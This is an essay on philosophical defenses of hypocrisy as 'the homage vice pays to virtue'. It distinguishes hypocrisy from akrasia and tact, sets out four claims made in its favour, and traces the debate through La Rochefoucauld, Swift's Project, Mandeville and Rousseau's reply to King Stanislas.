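# Defenses of hypocrisy as the tribute vice pays to virtue

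## What hypocrisy is and what its defenders claim

Hypocrisy is professing a standard, motive or virtue that one does not have or does not act on, in a way that misleads others or oneself. The word comes, through church Latin, from a Greek root for acting a part in a play. Religious and moral writers have condemned hypocrisy since biblical times, and it is still among the most common charges in politics. Fewer writers have defended it, usually starting from the remark by La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French duke and moralist, that hypocrisy is a homage vice pays to virtue. They argue that a society whose members profess standards they fail to meet may be better off than one that drops the pretense. To test this claim, it helps to know which conduct counts as hypocrisy, because several things that look like it are easy to defend and some of them are not hypocrisy.

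Suppose Anna tells her colleagues that nobody should eat factory-farmed meat. She lets them assume that she lives by this, but she eats it at home several nights a week. Philosophers use cases much like hers. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein 2017) begins with a moralistic vegan friend who sneaks the occasional steak.

Anna need not have lied to mislead her colleagues. Everything she said about farm animals may be true, and she may believe it. Her colleagues are misled because people usually assume that someone who condemns a practice avoids it, and Anna does not correct that assumption. A speaker can cancel it with what Isserow and Klein call a disowning preface, such as "do as I say and not as I do". Isserow and Klein also observe that if hypocrites were merely liars, nobody would need a special category for condemning them.

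If Anna had instead sincerely given up meat, given in one evening, regretted it and told her friends, she would have shown weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia. This means failing to act on a standard one sincerely accepts. But a person can feel guilty about lapsing and still be a hypocrite. Rossi (2021), in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, discusses several versions of the story of Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit while secretly having it. In one invented version, Haggard is weak-willed. He lapses once, feels tremendous guilt, discloses what he did and steps down. In another, he keeps lapsing and reproaches himself each time, but he goes on blaming others and never tries to change, because a closer look would spoil his picture of himself as a pious man. Rossi counts this second Haggard as a hypocrite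 even though his self-reproach is real, because he demands that other people take a responsibility he does not take himself.

A change of mind can be just as hard to classify. Rossi's example is Polly, a new geology graduate who says that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral. She then hears that the starting salary is $500,000, and some weeks later she has a job with BP. She explains that the science turned out to be less clear than she thought. Polly is a hypocrite if the salary biased her reading and she tells herself that the evidence changed her mind, but not if the salary only prompted her to read more and the reading changed her view.

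Politeness is a different case. Suppose a rival wins a prize that you think you deserved, and you offer hearty congratulations despite your envy. Westacott (2026), in *Why Do People Hate Hypocrisy?*, classes this as hypocrisy about feelings and thinks it is clearly the better course. It would also count as hypocrisy under the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's definition, on which a hypocrite tries to "appear activated by a motive other than one's real motive". Szabados (1979), in *Hypocrisy*, set out to show that Ryle's definition cannot be right, and tact is one reason to doubt it. Where everyone knows the convention, the winner learns very little about the speaker's feelings from hearty congratulations, and the speaker claims no virtue by offering them.

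Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. The entry *Hypocrisy* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, distinguishes a formal sense (claiming standards one does not hold) from an informal one (failing to live up to standards one may sincerely hold). Alicke and colleagues (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, studied what laypeople count as hypocrisy. According to Rossi's summary, their respondents often applied the word even to parents who admit their own past drug use while telling their children to abstain. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because an argument for tolerating parents who hide nothing is not enough to justify tolerating pretense.

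### Rossi's account and the noble hypocrite

Rossi's own account has two parts. First, the hypocrite displays an inconsistent pair of actions or attitudes that express what she values or claims to value. The inconsistency may be between two beliefs, between a norm and an act that violates it, or between a belief about herself and the truth, as with Polly's belief about why she changed her mind. Second, the pair reflects badly on her because it manifests pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality, or a passing attitude typical of one of these vices. In all four vices, the person represents herself as better than she is.

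The second condition excludes people who are inconsistent for other reasons. Rossi imagines Fritz, who condemns parents for gambling with large sums and then sends $25,000 to an email correspondent who claims to be a prince. Fritz believes that trusting a prince is not a gamble. He contradicts his own values and looks foolish, but he isn't a hypocrite.

Rossi does not think hypocrisy requires deception, or even self-deception. In the biblical story, King David takes another man's wife and has the man killed, then is furious when he hears about a rich man who slaughtered a poor man's only lamb. On Rossi's reading, David may hold no false belief about himself; he may simply never have examined his own conduct. That is a fair extension of the word, but the defenses of hypocrisy depend on someone keeping up an appearance, and if David never noticed that the standard applied to him, he was not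 honoring it.

The "noble hypocrite" complicates the idea that hypocrisy is offensive. Isserow and Klein describe a father who hides his smoking from his children and condemns the habit because he worries about their health. If they found his cigarettes, they could fairly call him a hypocrite, yet he offends almost nobody. In *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, Shea resolves the puzzle by distinguishing two senses of the word. In the thin, everyday sense, a hypocrite is anyone who does something and blames others for doing it, so the noble hypocrite qualifies. In the narrower sense, hypocrisy is the vice of making an exception of oneself to escape the pain of blame one believes one deserves, either by hiding the deed or by convincing oneself that one's own case is different.

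Rossi considers the harder case of Franck, a Jewish man who lives under Nazi occupation on forged papers and sometimes denounces Jews in public to avoid suspicion. Some philosophers call Franck a blameless hypocrite. Rossi finds it more natural to say that he is not a hypocrite, because he shows none of the four vices. Rossi also cites Alicke and colleagues, who found that people attribute hypocrisy less readily when the motive is prosocial. But according to the Next Big Idea Club's *The Strange, Fascinating Psychology of Hypocrisy*, people who learned that the founder of a website for extramarital affairs was faithful to his own wife rated him as much more hypocritical, and also thought better of him.

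The word can be used either way, but the choice changes what a defense of hypocrisy has to prove. Westacott's list of excusable hypocrites includes Oskar Schindler, who posed as a loyal Nazi while sheltering Jewish workers in his factories. If Schindler counts, some hypocrisy is obviously good, but showing this achieves little because the hypocrisy that worries people hides bad conduct. A defense that matters has to cover Anna and people much worse than her.

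### Sincere and reputational ideals

Anna's lunchtime speech leaves open whether she holds the ideal but fails to live up to it, or only professes it for the others at the table. Rossi's notion of a commitment describes the sincere case well. A commitment is a judgment that something is right or desirable, together with at least some motivation to act on it for that reason. Someone can therefore sincerely hold an ideal and fail to meet it for years, as long as they keep some motivation to act on it.

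A reputational ideal is one that a person professes mainly because doing so earns approval or avoids blame. In *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, Jeffers and Schaefer (2025) explain the condemnation of hypocrites as a defense against false signals. They build their model around a pure case, in which a meat-lover tells an interviewer that she is a vegan only because she wants a comfortable job at a vegan organization.

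Real cases are presumably mixed, and outsiders cannot tell how much of each motive is present, since Anna would say and eat the same things either way. Better clues come from what she does when the ideal is easy to follow and nobody is watching, or from how she would feel if her friends stopped caring about animals. If she would be relieved, the ideal was mostly theirs, though she may not know herself how she would feel.

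### Four claims

People who defend hypocrisy may be making any of four claims, and an argument for one is often treated as support for the others.

The evidential claim, which is the tribute claim in its strict sense, is that a pretense of virtue shows that the pretender acknowledges the standard he breaks. *The Virtue of Hypocrisy*, by Gill, reads La Rochefoucauld as saying that people who disguise their unworthy thoughts implicitly admit that there is a better way. Franck is the obvious counterexample, because his speeches against the Jews show that the Nazis have power over him but don't show what he respects. Any calculated pretense does show that the pretender expects somebody who matters to him to hold the standard. Gill's reading would also need signs that appear without an audience, such as private shame or excuses that nobody asked for. A hypocrite who cheerfully drops the standard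 as soon as his audience changes is evidence against that reading.

The comparative claim is that hypocrisy is better than open vice, meaning breaking a standard without pretending to accept it. O'Brien and Whelan (2022) argue in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that the hypocrite at least says the right thing, which is better than both doing and saying the wrong thing. Many liberal democracies violate the human rights they preach, and O'Brien and Whelan think it would be significantly worse if those countries stopped preaching. Westacott agrees, and prefers a soft-hearted hypocrite to a sincere brute. His comparisons are not quite fair, however. He compares a man who regularly inflicts serious violence on his wife, and thinks he has a right to, with one who denies any such right, is occasionally abusive and feels terrible remorse. The second man is better partly because he is less violent, whereas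 a fair comparison would keep the conduct the same and vary only the pretense.

With conduct fixed, intuition is much less friendly to the hypocrite. Jeffers and Schaefer write the normal pattern of moral judgment as a sum, M(w, a) = m_w(w) + m_a(a), where w is what a person says, a is what she does, and the verdict on the whole is the verdict on the words plus the verdict on the deed. Judgments of hypocrisy break this rule. An employer who denounces racism and hires like a bigot earns no credit for the speeches; they make him look worse. Jeffers and Schaefer add that people object to the mismatch even when they have no quarrel with either half. Westacott denies this, and holds that we are disgusted only where we already disapprove of the deed. The case of Larry Craig, an American senator, tells against him. Craig backed measures against homosexuals and solicited sex in a men's bathroom,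 and O'Brien and Whelan report the philosopher Daniela Dover's observation that liberals were appalled though they saw nothing wrong with the sex. (Westacott could answer that they disapproved of the politics.)

Still, these verdicts judge people, and the comparative claim is mainly about which arrangement leaves people better off. Evidence for it would be a case in which the same wrong does less harm, or spreads less, because the wrongdoers feel obliged to deny it. The claim is weakened if the denial protects the wrong, as when the authoritarian politicians Westacott mentions proclaim their belief in democracy while they dismantle it.

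The developmental claim is that pretense, or at least an unmet ideal, improves conduct over time. The mechanism would be aspirational pressure, the pull of a professed but unmet ideal on later behavior. Some of that pressure may come from other people. O'Brien and Whelan argue that values declared in constitutions and party platforms give citizens standards for holding each other to account and a vocabulary for demanding change. Some of it may also come from within. Bergman (2021), in *The case for hypocrisy*, imagines John, who becomes convinced that buying factory-farmed eggs is wrong, keeps buying them out of habit, and feels bad about being a hypocrite. John may then stop buying the eggs, but he may equally decide that buying them was never wrong, or find a way to forget the matter.

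Bergman concludes that John should tolerate the inconsistency for a while, since a man who can live with it may eventually buy a better brand of eggs or donate to an animal charity. But the discomfort also drove the good outcome, so tolerating the inconsistency may weaken the pressure to change as well as the temptation to rationalize. In a reply to Bergman, Lukas Gloor argues that someone who admits he falls short is not a hypocrite and can keep his ideal without pretending to be a saint. If people who admit their failures move toward the ideal as much as people who conceal them, the improvement is due to the ideal and not the pretense.

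Evidence for the developmental claim would be that people or governments that profess a standard later behave better than others that began with the same conduct and professed nothing. The comparison is difficult because those who profess a standard may already have been on their way to meeting it. The claim fails if conduct does not improve, or if people lower their standards to match it. Anyone who wants to serve people's ideals, and not only their habits, must decide how much weight to give a standard that people profess but do not keep. Ignoring such standards removes a way for people to improve if the claim is true, but if it is false, enforcing them may hold people to rules they never wanted to live under.

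The political claim is that free public life requires some pretense. Democratic politicians have to compromise and get along with people whose views they dislike, so they sign up to positions they do not fully endorse. O'Brien and Whelan add that citizens gain from being able to be somewhat different people in different roles. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, the political theorist Ruth Grant said that hypocrisy in politics may be morally necessary, given no plausible alternative way of achieving comparable goods. Working examples of candid coalition-building would weaken the political claim, as would evidence that the pretense mostly protects corruption. It is also easier to show that politics needs tact and role-playing than that it needs deceit. O'Brien and Whelan count any mismatch between what people say and what they do as hypocrisy, and accept that on stricter definitions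 some of their cases only look like hypocrisy.

One of the four claims can be true while another is false. If the adulterers in a town sincerely revere fidelity and hide their affairs out of shame, but the rate of adultery never changes, the evidential claim is true there and the developmental claim is false. A government might also profess humane treatment of prisoners while torturing them in secret. If the profession conceals the torture for ten years and then gives a court grounds to end it, the ideal did eventually improve conduct, but the prisoners of those ten years might have fared better under a regime whose open cruelty provoked resistance at once. Party discipline requires Republican politicians to endorse the pro-life position on abortion and Democrats the pro-choice one, whatever they privately think. That conformity may hold both parties together, which would fit the political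 claim, but it doesn't show which position the politicians themselves respect.

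## La Rochefoucauld, Swift and Mandeville, 1665–1732

François de La Rochefoucauld turned to moral reflection after failing at politics. He plotted against Cardinal Richelieu, spent a week in the Bastille for it, and later fought on the losing side in the Fronde, the revolt of the French nobility against the court around 1650. J. W. Willis Bund and J. Hain Friswell, who translated his book in 1871 as *Reflections; or Sentences and Moral Maxims*, repeat the critic Sainte-Beuve's view that the deceit La Rochefoucauld encountered in those years is the key to the maxims. La Rochefoucauld published the book in 1665 and kept revising it until 1678.

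La Rochefoucauld's maxim 218 reads "L'hypocrisie est un hommage que le vice rend à la vertu" (hypocrisy is a homage that vice pays to virtue). Many people know it with "tribute" instead of "homage". In the list of English versions on the quotation site WIST (2023), Stanhope has "homage" in 1694, and the earliest "tribute" dates from 1917. A tribute is a payment, often one that a stronger power exacts. Homage was originally the ceremony in which a vassal publicly acknowledged his lord, and it came to mean any outward mark of respect. La Rochefoucauld uses the word again in *Réflexions ou sentences et maximes morales* when he explains why people despise a ruler's favorites. He thinks they withhold their own homage because they cannot take away what earns the favorites everyone else's. Courtiers bow to a favorite because he has power, and many of them hate him. If the homage in maxim 218 is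 of the same kind, a hypocrite may honor virtue without loving it.

In the book's epigraph, La Rochefoucauld writes that our virtues are, most often, only vices in disguise. This makes the maxim stranger, because it seems to follow that vice usually pays its homage to more vice. The words "most often" do leave room for real virtue, and he describes perfect courage as doing without witnesses what one could do with the whole world watching. But a hypocrite can manage without real virtue as long as other people admire the name of it, and La Rochefoucauld observed that the name of virtue serves self-interest as effectively as the vices do.

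On this reading, the maxim supports only the modest evidential claim, that hypocrisy is a sign of what the hypocrite's audience respects. Gill's stronger reading also requires the hypocrite to feel ashamed in private, but La Rochefoucauld thought we easily forget our faults when nobody else knows about them.

La Rochefoucauld does not say in maxim 218 that the homage vice pays to virtue does any good. Elsewhere he writes that truth does less good in the world than the appearance of truth does harm, and that truly honorable people know their faults perfectly and confess them. Yet later defenders of hypocrisy could find most of their materials in his book. He thought that virtue would not go so far without vanity for company, that wanting to deserve praise strengthens virtue, and that people could not live together for long if they did not deceive one another. His remarks on example come closest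 to a defense. He says we copy good actions out of rivalry, and bad ones out of a malice that shame had held back until someone's example released it. If that is right, vice should spread less when people hide it, as the comparative claim requires. But he did not connect this thought with hypocrisy, and maxim 218 by itself is a description, though Rousseau still attacked it in 1751.

### Swift's Project

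Jonathan Swift, the Irish clergyman and satirist, believed La Rochefoucauld's maxims. He wrote in verse that they were drawn from nature and that the fault lay in mankind. In his anonymous 1709 pamphlet, *A Project for the Advancement of Religion, and the Reformation of Manners*, he made an argument that La Rochefoucauld had not made. He proposed that a government should reward piety, even though most of the piety it gets will be false.

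In the text that Temple Scott edited for *The Prose Works of Jonathan Swift, D.D.* (1898), Swift starts from the claim that the English have stopped hiding their vices. He says a man will tell you that he was drunk last night as casually as he would tell you the time. Hardly one in a hundred of the gentry appears to him to act on any religious principle, and senior army officers have told him that they cannot think of three colleagues who believe a syllable of the Gospel. He thinks Queen Anne's good example has changed very little.

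Swift wants the Queen, who controls appointments, to make piety and virtue necessary for office and favor, starting with her own household. Her servants would have to go to church every week, take the sacrament four times a year and keep up at least the appearance of temperance and chastity, or lose their places. Ministers, judges and officers would face a similar test. He also suggests traveling commissioners, modeled on the Roman censors, who would collect complaints about the morals of officials and report to the court on oath. He expects the reform to spread through fashion, since London imitates the court and the country imitates London.

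To the objection that his scheme would increase hypocrisy, Swift answers "I readily believe it would", but he argues that the advantage would still be great if one person in twenty came to true piety and the other nineteen were only hypocrites. He also thinks hypocrisy is better than open vice, because it "wears the livery of religion" (the uniform of a great household's servants), and hypocrites acknowledge religion's authority and take care not to give scandal. Keeping up a disguise for years, he adds, is so tiring, risky and expensive that men would sooner give up the vice. And he believes that religion is often like love, "which, by much dissembling, at last grows real".

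The sum is easy to write out. Let g be the good done by one true conversion, and h the change, for better or worse, when one openly vicious man becomes a hypocrite. Twenty men then yield

g + 19h.

If h, the net good done by each new hypocrite, is zero or more, Swift's scheme is worthwhile at any rate of conversion, even one in a thousand. If h is negative, a rate of one in twenty makes the scheme worthwhile only when a conversion does more than nineteen times as much good as a new hypocrite does harm. So we can't judge the scheme from that ratio without knowing whether h is negative. Swift gives his reason for thinking h is positive in the remark about livery and scandal.

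Swift may be right that making people hide their vices would reduce some of them. He repeats a common charge that army officers had brought heavy drinking back into fashion after it had almost died out in England, and that young noblemen had shamelessly taken it up from them. This is hearsay about one vice, but it's the kind of case that would support his argument. Drinking and gambling spread through company, and a man who has to drink alone behind a locked door doesn't draw others into the habit and may well tire of it himself.

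Swift's defense of hypocrisy works less well for fraud. He calls drunkenness and gaming trifles beside the cheating by tradesmen, lawyers and officials, and he has heard that corrupt officeholders intercept at least a third of the six million pounds raised each year for the public service. An embezzler already hides what he does, so making vice disgraceful gives him little more to conceal, and a reputation for piety would help him avoid suspicion.

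The reform would also make honest men harder to identify. A thousand gentlemen would include ten sincere believers by Swift's estimate of one in a hundred. Nobody in his England gained much by looking devout, so most of those who looked devout were sincere. If the Queen made piety the road to office, all thousand complied, and one in twenty of the other 990 truly converted, there would be about sixty believers and 940 hypocrites. But all thousand would now take the sacrament, so a minister who chose one of them on that basis would have about one chance in seventeen of getting a believer. Swift wanted the reform partly because he blamed dishonesty, not lack of ability, for nine in ten badly run offices. Yet his test would favor good actors, and he himself says that even the proudest man will act humble when he wants something badly enough.

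Swift doesn't consider two drawbacks of his proposal. Unbelievers who refuse to feign belief would lose their positions to others who are willing to. Those who do pretend would take communion four times a year without believing in it, which one might expect Swift, a clergyman, to count as a harm.

Swift also leaves out enforcement, though he describes its dangers elsewhere in the same pamphlet. He complains that the existing religious societies have become a trade for "little knavish informers". Some justices of the peace, he says, take protection money from brothels, and the women have to work twice as hard to pay it, so the magistrates double the debauchery. Commissioners with power over every official's career would have had even more opportunity for corruption.

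The last claim is that pretense eventually wears out vice or turns into virtue, but Swift names nobody to whom this happened. La Rochefoucauld, whom he trusted on human nature, denied it about love, writing that no disguise can feign love for long where it is absent. He also thought that people who are used to disguising themselves from others end up disguising themselves from themselves. A courtier who has gone to church for ten years to keep his post may have become devout, or he may be no better and merely think he is. Swift's argument is stronger over the long run. He says that once duty and interest coincide, duty will take root in people's natures, and one wicked prince could not easily undo the change. Children raised where everyone at least professes a standard may take it more seriously than their parents did, though they may also notice how their parents behave.

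Some scholars doubt that Swift meant any of this. In his *Argument Against Abolishing Christianity*, written in 1708, he invented a speaker who defends only "nominal" Christianity, because restoring the real kind would ruin trade, and who ends by warning that abolition might lower the price of Bank and East India stock by one percent. Swift is plainly mocking this man, yet the *Project* would produce nineteen nominal Christians for every real one. Peterson (1967), in *Swift's Project*, argued that it was satire too. According to the summary in Harth's *Swift's "Project"* (1969), Peterson thought its targets were chiefly reformers and their societies, people with grand schemes, nominal Christians and the leading Whig politicians. Peterson's main reason was that, if the *Project* is read straight, Swift recommends a vice he attacked in *A Tale of a Tub* and *Gulliver's Travels*. In Van Meter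 and Peterson's *On Peterson on Swift* (1971), Van Meter complained that Peterson and Harth had left the issue where it began.

The evidence favors the serious reading. Richard Steele praised the pamphlet in the *Tatler* as the work of a wise and pious man. The Earl of Berkeley, to whose wife Swift dedicated it, wanted the Archbishop of York to give the Queen a copy. McLaverty, in *An Introduction to: Project for the Advancement of Religion*, notes that it was published by Swift's regular bookseller, Benjamin Tooke, whose imprint appeared on Swift's formal and serious works. Quinlan (1956), in *Swift's Project for the Advancement of Religion and the Reformation of Manners*, reports that Swift later cited the pamphlet as proof that he had publicly opposed the Whigs' low-church position, which would be odd if he had written it as a parody.

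Quinlan also suspects a personal motive. Swift wanted promotion in the church, *A Tale of a Tub* had made him look irreverent, and a pious pamphlet might repair his reputation. Temple Scott thought Swift too honest for that. If Quinlan is right, Swift was displaying piety to win promotion, just as he wanted everyone else to do, though his piety may have been real. He took a similar approach to his own religious doubts, holding that he did not have to answer to God for them as long as he hid them from others, tried to subdue them and did not let them affect his conduct.

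### Mandeville on pride and shame

Steele was campaigning for moral reform in the *Tatler*. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, wrote thirty-two issues of *The Female Tatler* against the campaign in 1709 and 1710 (Tolonen and Douglass, *Bernard Mandeville*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In 1705 he had published a poem about a rich and crooked beehive whose bees complain of fraud and suddenly become honest. Lawyers, jailers and locksmiths lose their work, the luxury trades fail, and the few remaining bees fly off to live in a hollow tree. In 1714 he reprinted the poem in *The Fable of the Bees* and added an essay on where moral standards come from.

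Mandeville argues that "the Moral Virtues are the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride". He assumes that people are selfish and will not deny themselves anything without compensation. The lawgivers who first wanted to civilize them had too few real rewards to go round, so they offered praise instead. They told people that human beings were noble creatures, far above the animals, and described two classes of men, the wretches who chase every appetite and the lofty spirits who conquer their passions for the public good. The proudest people endured great hardship to count themselves among the lofty spirits. Others lacked the resolution but were ashamed to belong with the wretches, so they hid their weaknesses and praised self-denial as loudly as anyone. Even the worst had a reason to praise it, because a man who means to indulge himself does best among people who restrain themselves.

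Hypocrites therefore help spread the standard from the beginning. Mandeville thinks some of them admired in others what they lacked themselves, while others were afraid of braver men or of their rulers. Both groups would have said the same things in public.

Mandeville illustrates the method with a nursery scene. A very small girl makes a clumsy curtsy, and the nurse, the maids and the mother praise it lavishly. Her older sister Molly, who curtsies very well, is close to tears at the injustice until somebody whispers that the praise is only to please the baby. Proud to be in on the secret, Molly then praises the baby more extravagantly than anyone. All of them are lying, and the child learns to curtsy much sooner than she otherwise would.

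Critics asked how the first lawgivers had become wise enough to do this. In his later books Mandeville relied much less on lawgivers and described norms that grew up over many generations, as individuals tried out rules and nobody foresaw the result. Turner (2023), reviewing Robin Douglass's *Mandeville's Fable*, reports that Douglass thinks the two ideas are compatible, since the order is unplanned but some people do try to make rules for others. Both accounts are conjecture, and Mandeville himself said only that things had happened this way or might have.

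Mandeville's argument about the present depends less on the history. By real virtue he meant a victory over the passions. When one passion defeats another, as when a man is generous because he wants admiration or stands his ground because he fears shame, Mandeville called the result counterfeited virtue. He doubted that real virtue was common and at times implied that nobody reaches it without divine help. But he thought counterfeited virtue was everywhere, and that society can run on it. He remarks that a man's education deliberately strengthens his sense of shame, and that a politician would sooner kill him than cure him of it.

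In the second part of *The Fable of the Bees* (1729) and in *An Enquiry into the Origin of Honour* (1732), Mandeville explained why people care so much about appearances. Everyone has an instinct, which he called self-liking, to value himself above his real worth. Everyone also half suspects that he is doing so, and looks to other people's good opinion for reassurance. But an open display of self-liking offends everybody else's, so polite people hide their own and flatter their neighbors', and both sides gain. Mandeville imagines six well-mannered people sharing seven or eight peaches. Whoever chooses first takes the worst one, to suggest that he thinks the others his betters. He doesn't believe this, and the others would do the same in his place, but they are easier to live with than people who say what they feel and grab the best peach.

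Tolonen and Douglass write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mandeville considered honor incompatible with both virtue and religion, yet central to holding European politics together. A gentleman who accepts a duel, for example, may risk his life because he fears disgrace more than death. Outward religion could serve a similar purpose, and Berkovski points to a passage in the *Origin of Honour* where Mandeville observes that a show of religion once played the role that politeness later took over. Berkovski's *Mandeville on self-liking, morality, and hypocrisy* (2022) argues that hypocrisy is built into the practice of moral judgment as Mandeville understands it, because that practice exploits our sensitivity to praise and blame.

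Swift and Mandeville tolerate hypocrisy for different reasons. Swift hopes that some hypocrites, or at least their children, will become sincere. Mandeville expects hypocrisy to improve people's behavior but not their motives. He even says that good manners inflame the passions, since a well-bred man enjoys his pride most when he hides it best. Because the motives don't change, the good behavior depends on an audience. Mandeville accepts this, and says that modesty is no virtue because it loses its force in the dark.

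Swift thought the only cure for thieving officials was to make religion fashionable. Mandeville would not have trusted this remedy. He thought that the best constitution is one that stays firm even if most men are knaves, and that people who clamor for moral reform usually do more harm than good.

The weakest part of Mandeville's theory is the claim that every motive is selfish. He says that if a baby is about to fall into a fire, we save it to spare ourselves the pain of watching. His contemporary Joseph Butler objected that pity is not selfish in any ordinary sense, since the other person's welfare satisfies it. Butler seems right, and if so, some of the conduct that Mandeville calls counterfeit is genuine. But Mandeville's account of manners and reputation can still hold without that claim. According to Turner, Douglass answers a similar criticism from Adam Smith by allowing that some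 people may act from love of virtue alone and adding that they are too rare to explain how whole societies behave.

Readers still disagree about whether Mandeville was defending hypocrisy. Some take him for a libertine who set the standard of virtue impossibly high as a joke, and others for a strict moralist who meant it. He had no patience with clergymen who deplored the morals of the age but were no better themselves. Douglass, according to King's College London's *Is hypocrisy essential for peaceful society?* (2021), has used Mandeville's work to ask which hypocrisy is malicious and which helps people live together in peace, and David Runciman has drawn on Mandeville for a theory of political hypocrisy.

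Mandeville also described a harm of keeping up appearances that Swift had left out. He imagines a modest and perhaps religious servant who has resisted temptation for years, gives way once and becomes pregnant. A servant can seldom hide a pregnancy, though rich people can sin in private. Her household thinks highly of her, and her last mistress took her for a saint. The more modest she is, the more the dread of exposure drives her toward killing the child, though she might have been a loving mother if she had been married. Prostitutes hardly ever kill their infants, he says, because they have no reputation left to protect.

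## Rousseau's attack and the answers of Kant and Hegel, 1751–1821

In his *Preface to "Narcissus, or the Lover of Himself"* (1753), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau named Mandeville among the writers whose dangerous doctrines had spread contempt for mankind. He also distrusted the polite manners that Mandeville thought society could run on. His *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, which won a prize from the Academy of Dijon in 1750, argued that learning and the arts had made people more agreeable but morally worse. Vogtensperger recounts in *Rousseau et les paradoxes de la transparence* (2025) that Rousseau compared the arts to garlands of flowers laid over iron chains and thought refined manners had begun a reign of appearances.

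Stanislas Leszczynski, a deposed king of Poland who ruled Lorraine as its duke, replied anonymously to Rousseau in the *Mercure de France* in September 1751 with *Réponse au discours qui a remporté le prix de l'Académie de Dijon*. He asked whether Rousseau would prefer vice to appear in the open and add scandal to crime. Even if politeness is only vanity hiding its weaknesses, he said, society gains when vicious people don't dare to show themselves as they are and have to pretend to be decent. He then repeated La Rochefoucauld's maxim with approval and added that hypocrisy, though odious in itself, protects weak souls from catching vice by example. With this reason, which La Rochefoucauld had not given, Leszczynski turned the maxim into an argument that hypocrisy is better than open vice.

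Rousseau answered within weeks. *Rousseau's Observations on Inequality and the Causes of Moral Corruption* describes his answer as the first full-scale defense of the *Discourse* and the longest he wrote. About a page of his answer deals with hypocrisy.

### The reply to Stanislas

In *Réponse au roi de Pologne duc de Lorraine* (1751), Rousseau says he would certainly want vice to show itself. Good people could then trust and esteem one another again, everyone would learn to beware of the wicked, and society would be safer. He would rather have an enemy attack him openly than strike him from behind.

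Swift's example of the thousand gentlemen partly supports Rousseau, since looking devout was good evidence of piety only while it brought no advantage. But Rousseau's argument also depends on vicious people showing their vices once nobody requires them to look good. Drinkers and gamblers might do so, but a swindler needs his victims' trust and would hide his intentions however tolerant his society was. Openness would therefore mostly identify people whose vices pose little danger to others.

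Rousseau answers the worry about adding scandal to crime by saying that he isn't sure about scandal but would like people not to add deceit. In the moral theology of the time, scandal meant conduct that leads others into sin, so the worry was the same as King Leszczynski's point about bad example. Rousseau calls the usual maxims about scandal very convenient for the vicious. If people followed them strictly, he says, they would have to let themselves be robbed and killed and never punish anyone, because a criminal on the wheel is a most scandalous sight. This joke is a weak argument, since a man dying on the wheel is unlikely to tempt the crowd to copy him. Rousseau is right that the fear of scandal shelters offenders, because anyone who hushes up a crime to avoid setting a bad example also protects the criminal. Beyond this he doesn't answer the claim that hidden vice spreads less. He quotes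 the maxim but leaves out the remark about weak souls that Leszczynski had attached to it.

Rousseau then attacks the maxim itself. Hypocrisy does pay homage to virtue, he says, in the way that Caesar's assassins paid it to Caesar when they threw themselves at his feet to kill him more surely. And nobody would say that a thief honors the master of a house by putting on its livery to rob it more easily. Leszczynski had used the image of livery, and Swift before him, but Rousseau puts it on a thief instead of a servant. The thief wears it for one evening and obeys nobody, whereas a servant has to work for the house, and Swift's courtiers would have had to stay sober and go to church for years.

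Both comparisons are good counterexamples to the idea that pretense always expresses respect. They don't refute the more modest claim that pretense is evidence of what somebody else respects, because the assassins knelt to a man who expected it, and the thief chose a coat that would get him past the porter. In both cases the disguise is also the means of doing the harm, whereas a man who drinks in secret and goes to church on Sunday doesn't use his churchgoing to get drunk. He may be mocking virtue or he may be ashamed of himself, and Rousseau's comparisons don't show which.

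Some of Rousseau's claims are moral judgments that no observation could refute. He holds that the hypocrite outrages virtue by profaning its emblems, and adds cowardice and deceit to his other vices. These judgments seem fair when applied to the assassins and the thief. But Leszczynski had already granted that hypocrisy is odious. An odious practice can still leave the neighbors better off than the alternative would, so Rousseau's argument also depends on his predictions.

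Rousseau's boldest claim is that hypocrites never reform. He thinks some great criminals keep a kind of pride and generosity even in crime, whereas a hypocrite's soul is like a corpse, with no warmth left in it. People have seen great villains repent and die like saints, he says, but nobody has ever seen a hypocrite become a good man. In his view, a wise man might have tried to convert Cartouche, a Paris bandit executed on the wheel in 1721, but not Cromwell, the Puritan general who ruled England after the execution of Charles I, and whom Rousseau took for an ambitious man feigning piety.

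Swift had predicted that hypocrites would reform but named none who had, and Rousseau's only example to the contrary is Cromwell. Experience also can't easily settle the question, because a hypocrite who reforms already looked virtuous. If a magistrate feigns honesty for ten years and then becomes honest, his neighbors see no change, but the whole town notices when a bandit takes to prayer. We should therefore expect to hear of reformed bandits and not of reformed hypocrites, even if hypocrites reform more often. For the same reason, Swift could not have identified reformed hypocrites even if there were some.

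Rousseau could have made a better argument by comparing what people gain from reforming. People reproach an open drunkard, and some may try to help him. A successful hypocrite already has their good opinion, so he would not gain it by reforming. Swift's best reply is his remark that a disguise is exhausting to keep up, but a man tired of pretending can also drop the pretense instead of reforming.

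The disagreement changes the sum for Swift's scheme, which came to g + 19h for twenty men, with g the good of a conversion and h that of a new hypocrite. If Rousseau is right, none of the twenty converts. Suppose also that a share p of them would have reformed if they had stayed in the open. The scheme then forfeits those conversions, and the result is

20h − 20pg = 20(h − pg).

Even if concealment does some good, so that h is positive, the scheme is a loss whenever pg is greater than h. If one in a hundred open sinners would have reformed, for example, the scheme is a loss when a conversion does more than a hundred times as much good as a concealment. Neither man had any idea what p was, and a believer in eternal salvation might well think a conversion does that much good.

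### The mask that Rousseau allowed

Rousseau's critics thought he was inconsistent because he attacked literature and went on writing it. Leszczynski had asked why such a learned man was preaching against learning. Rousseau replied that he adored virtue, and that he knew only too well from his own heart how far loving it is from practicing it. In the preface to *Narcissus*, a comedy he said he had written at eighteen, he argued that even if his conduct contradicted his principles, this would show that he behaved badly, not that he spoke in bad faith. If people's actions proved what they believe, he added, there would not be a single Christian on earth. His attack on hypocrisy therefore does not apply to people who sincerely hold principles but are too weak to follow them.

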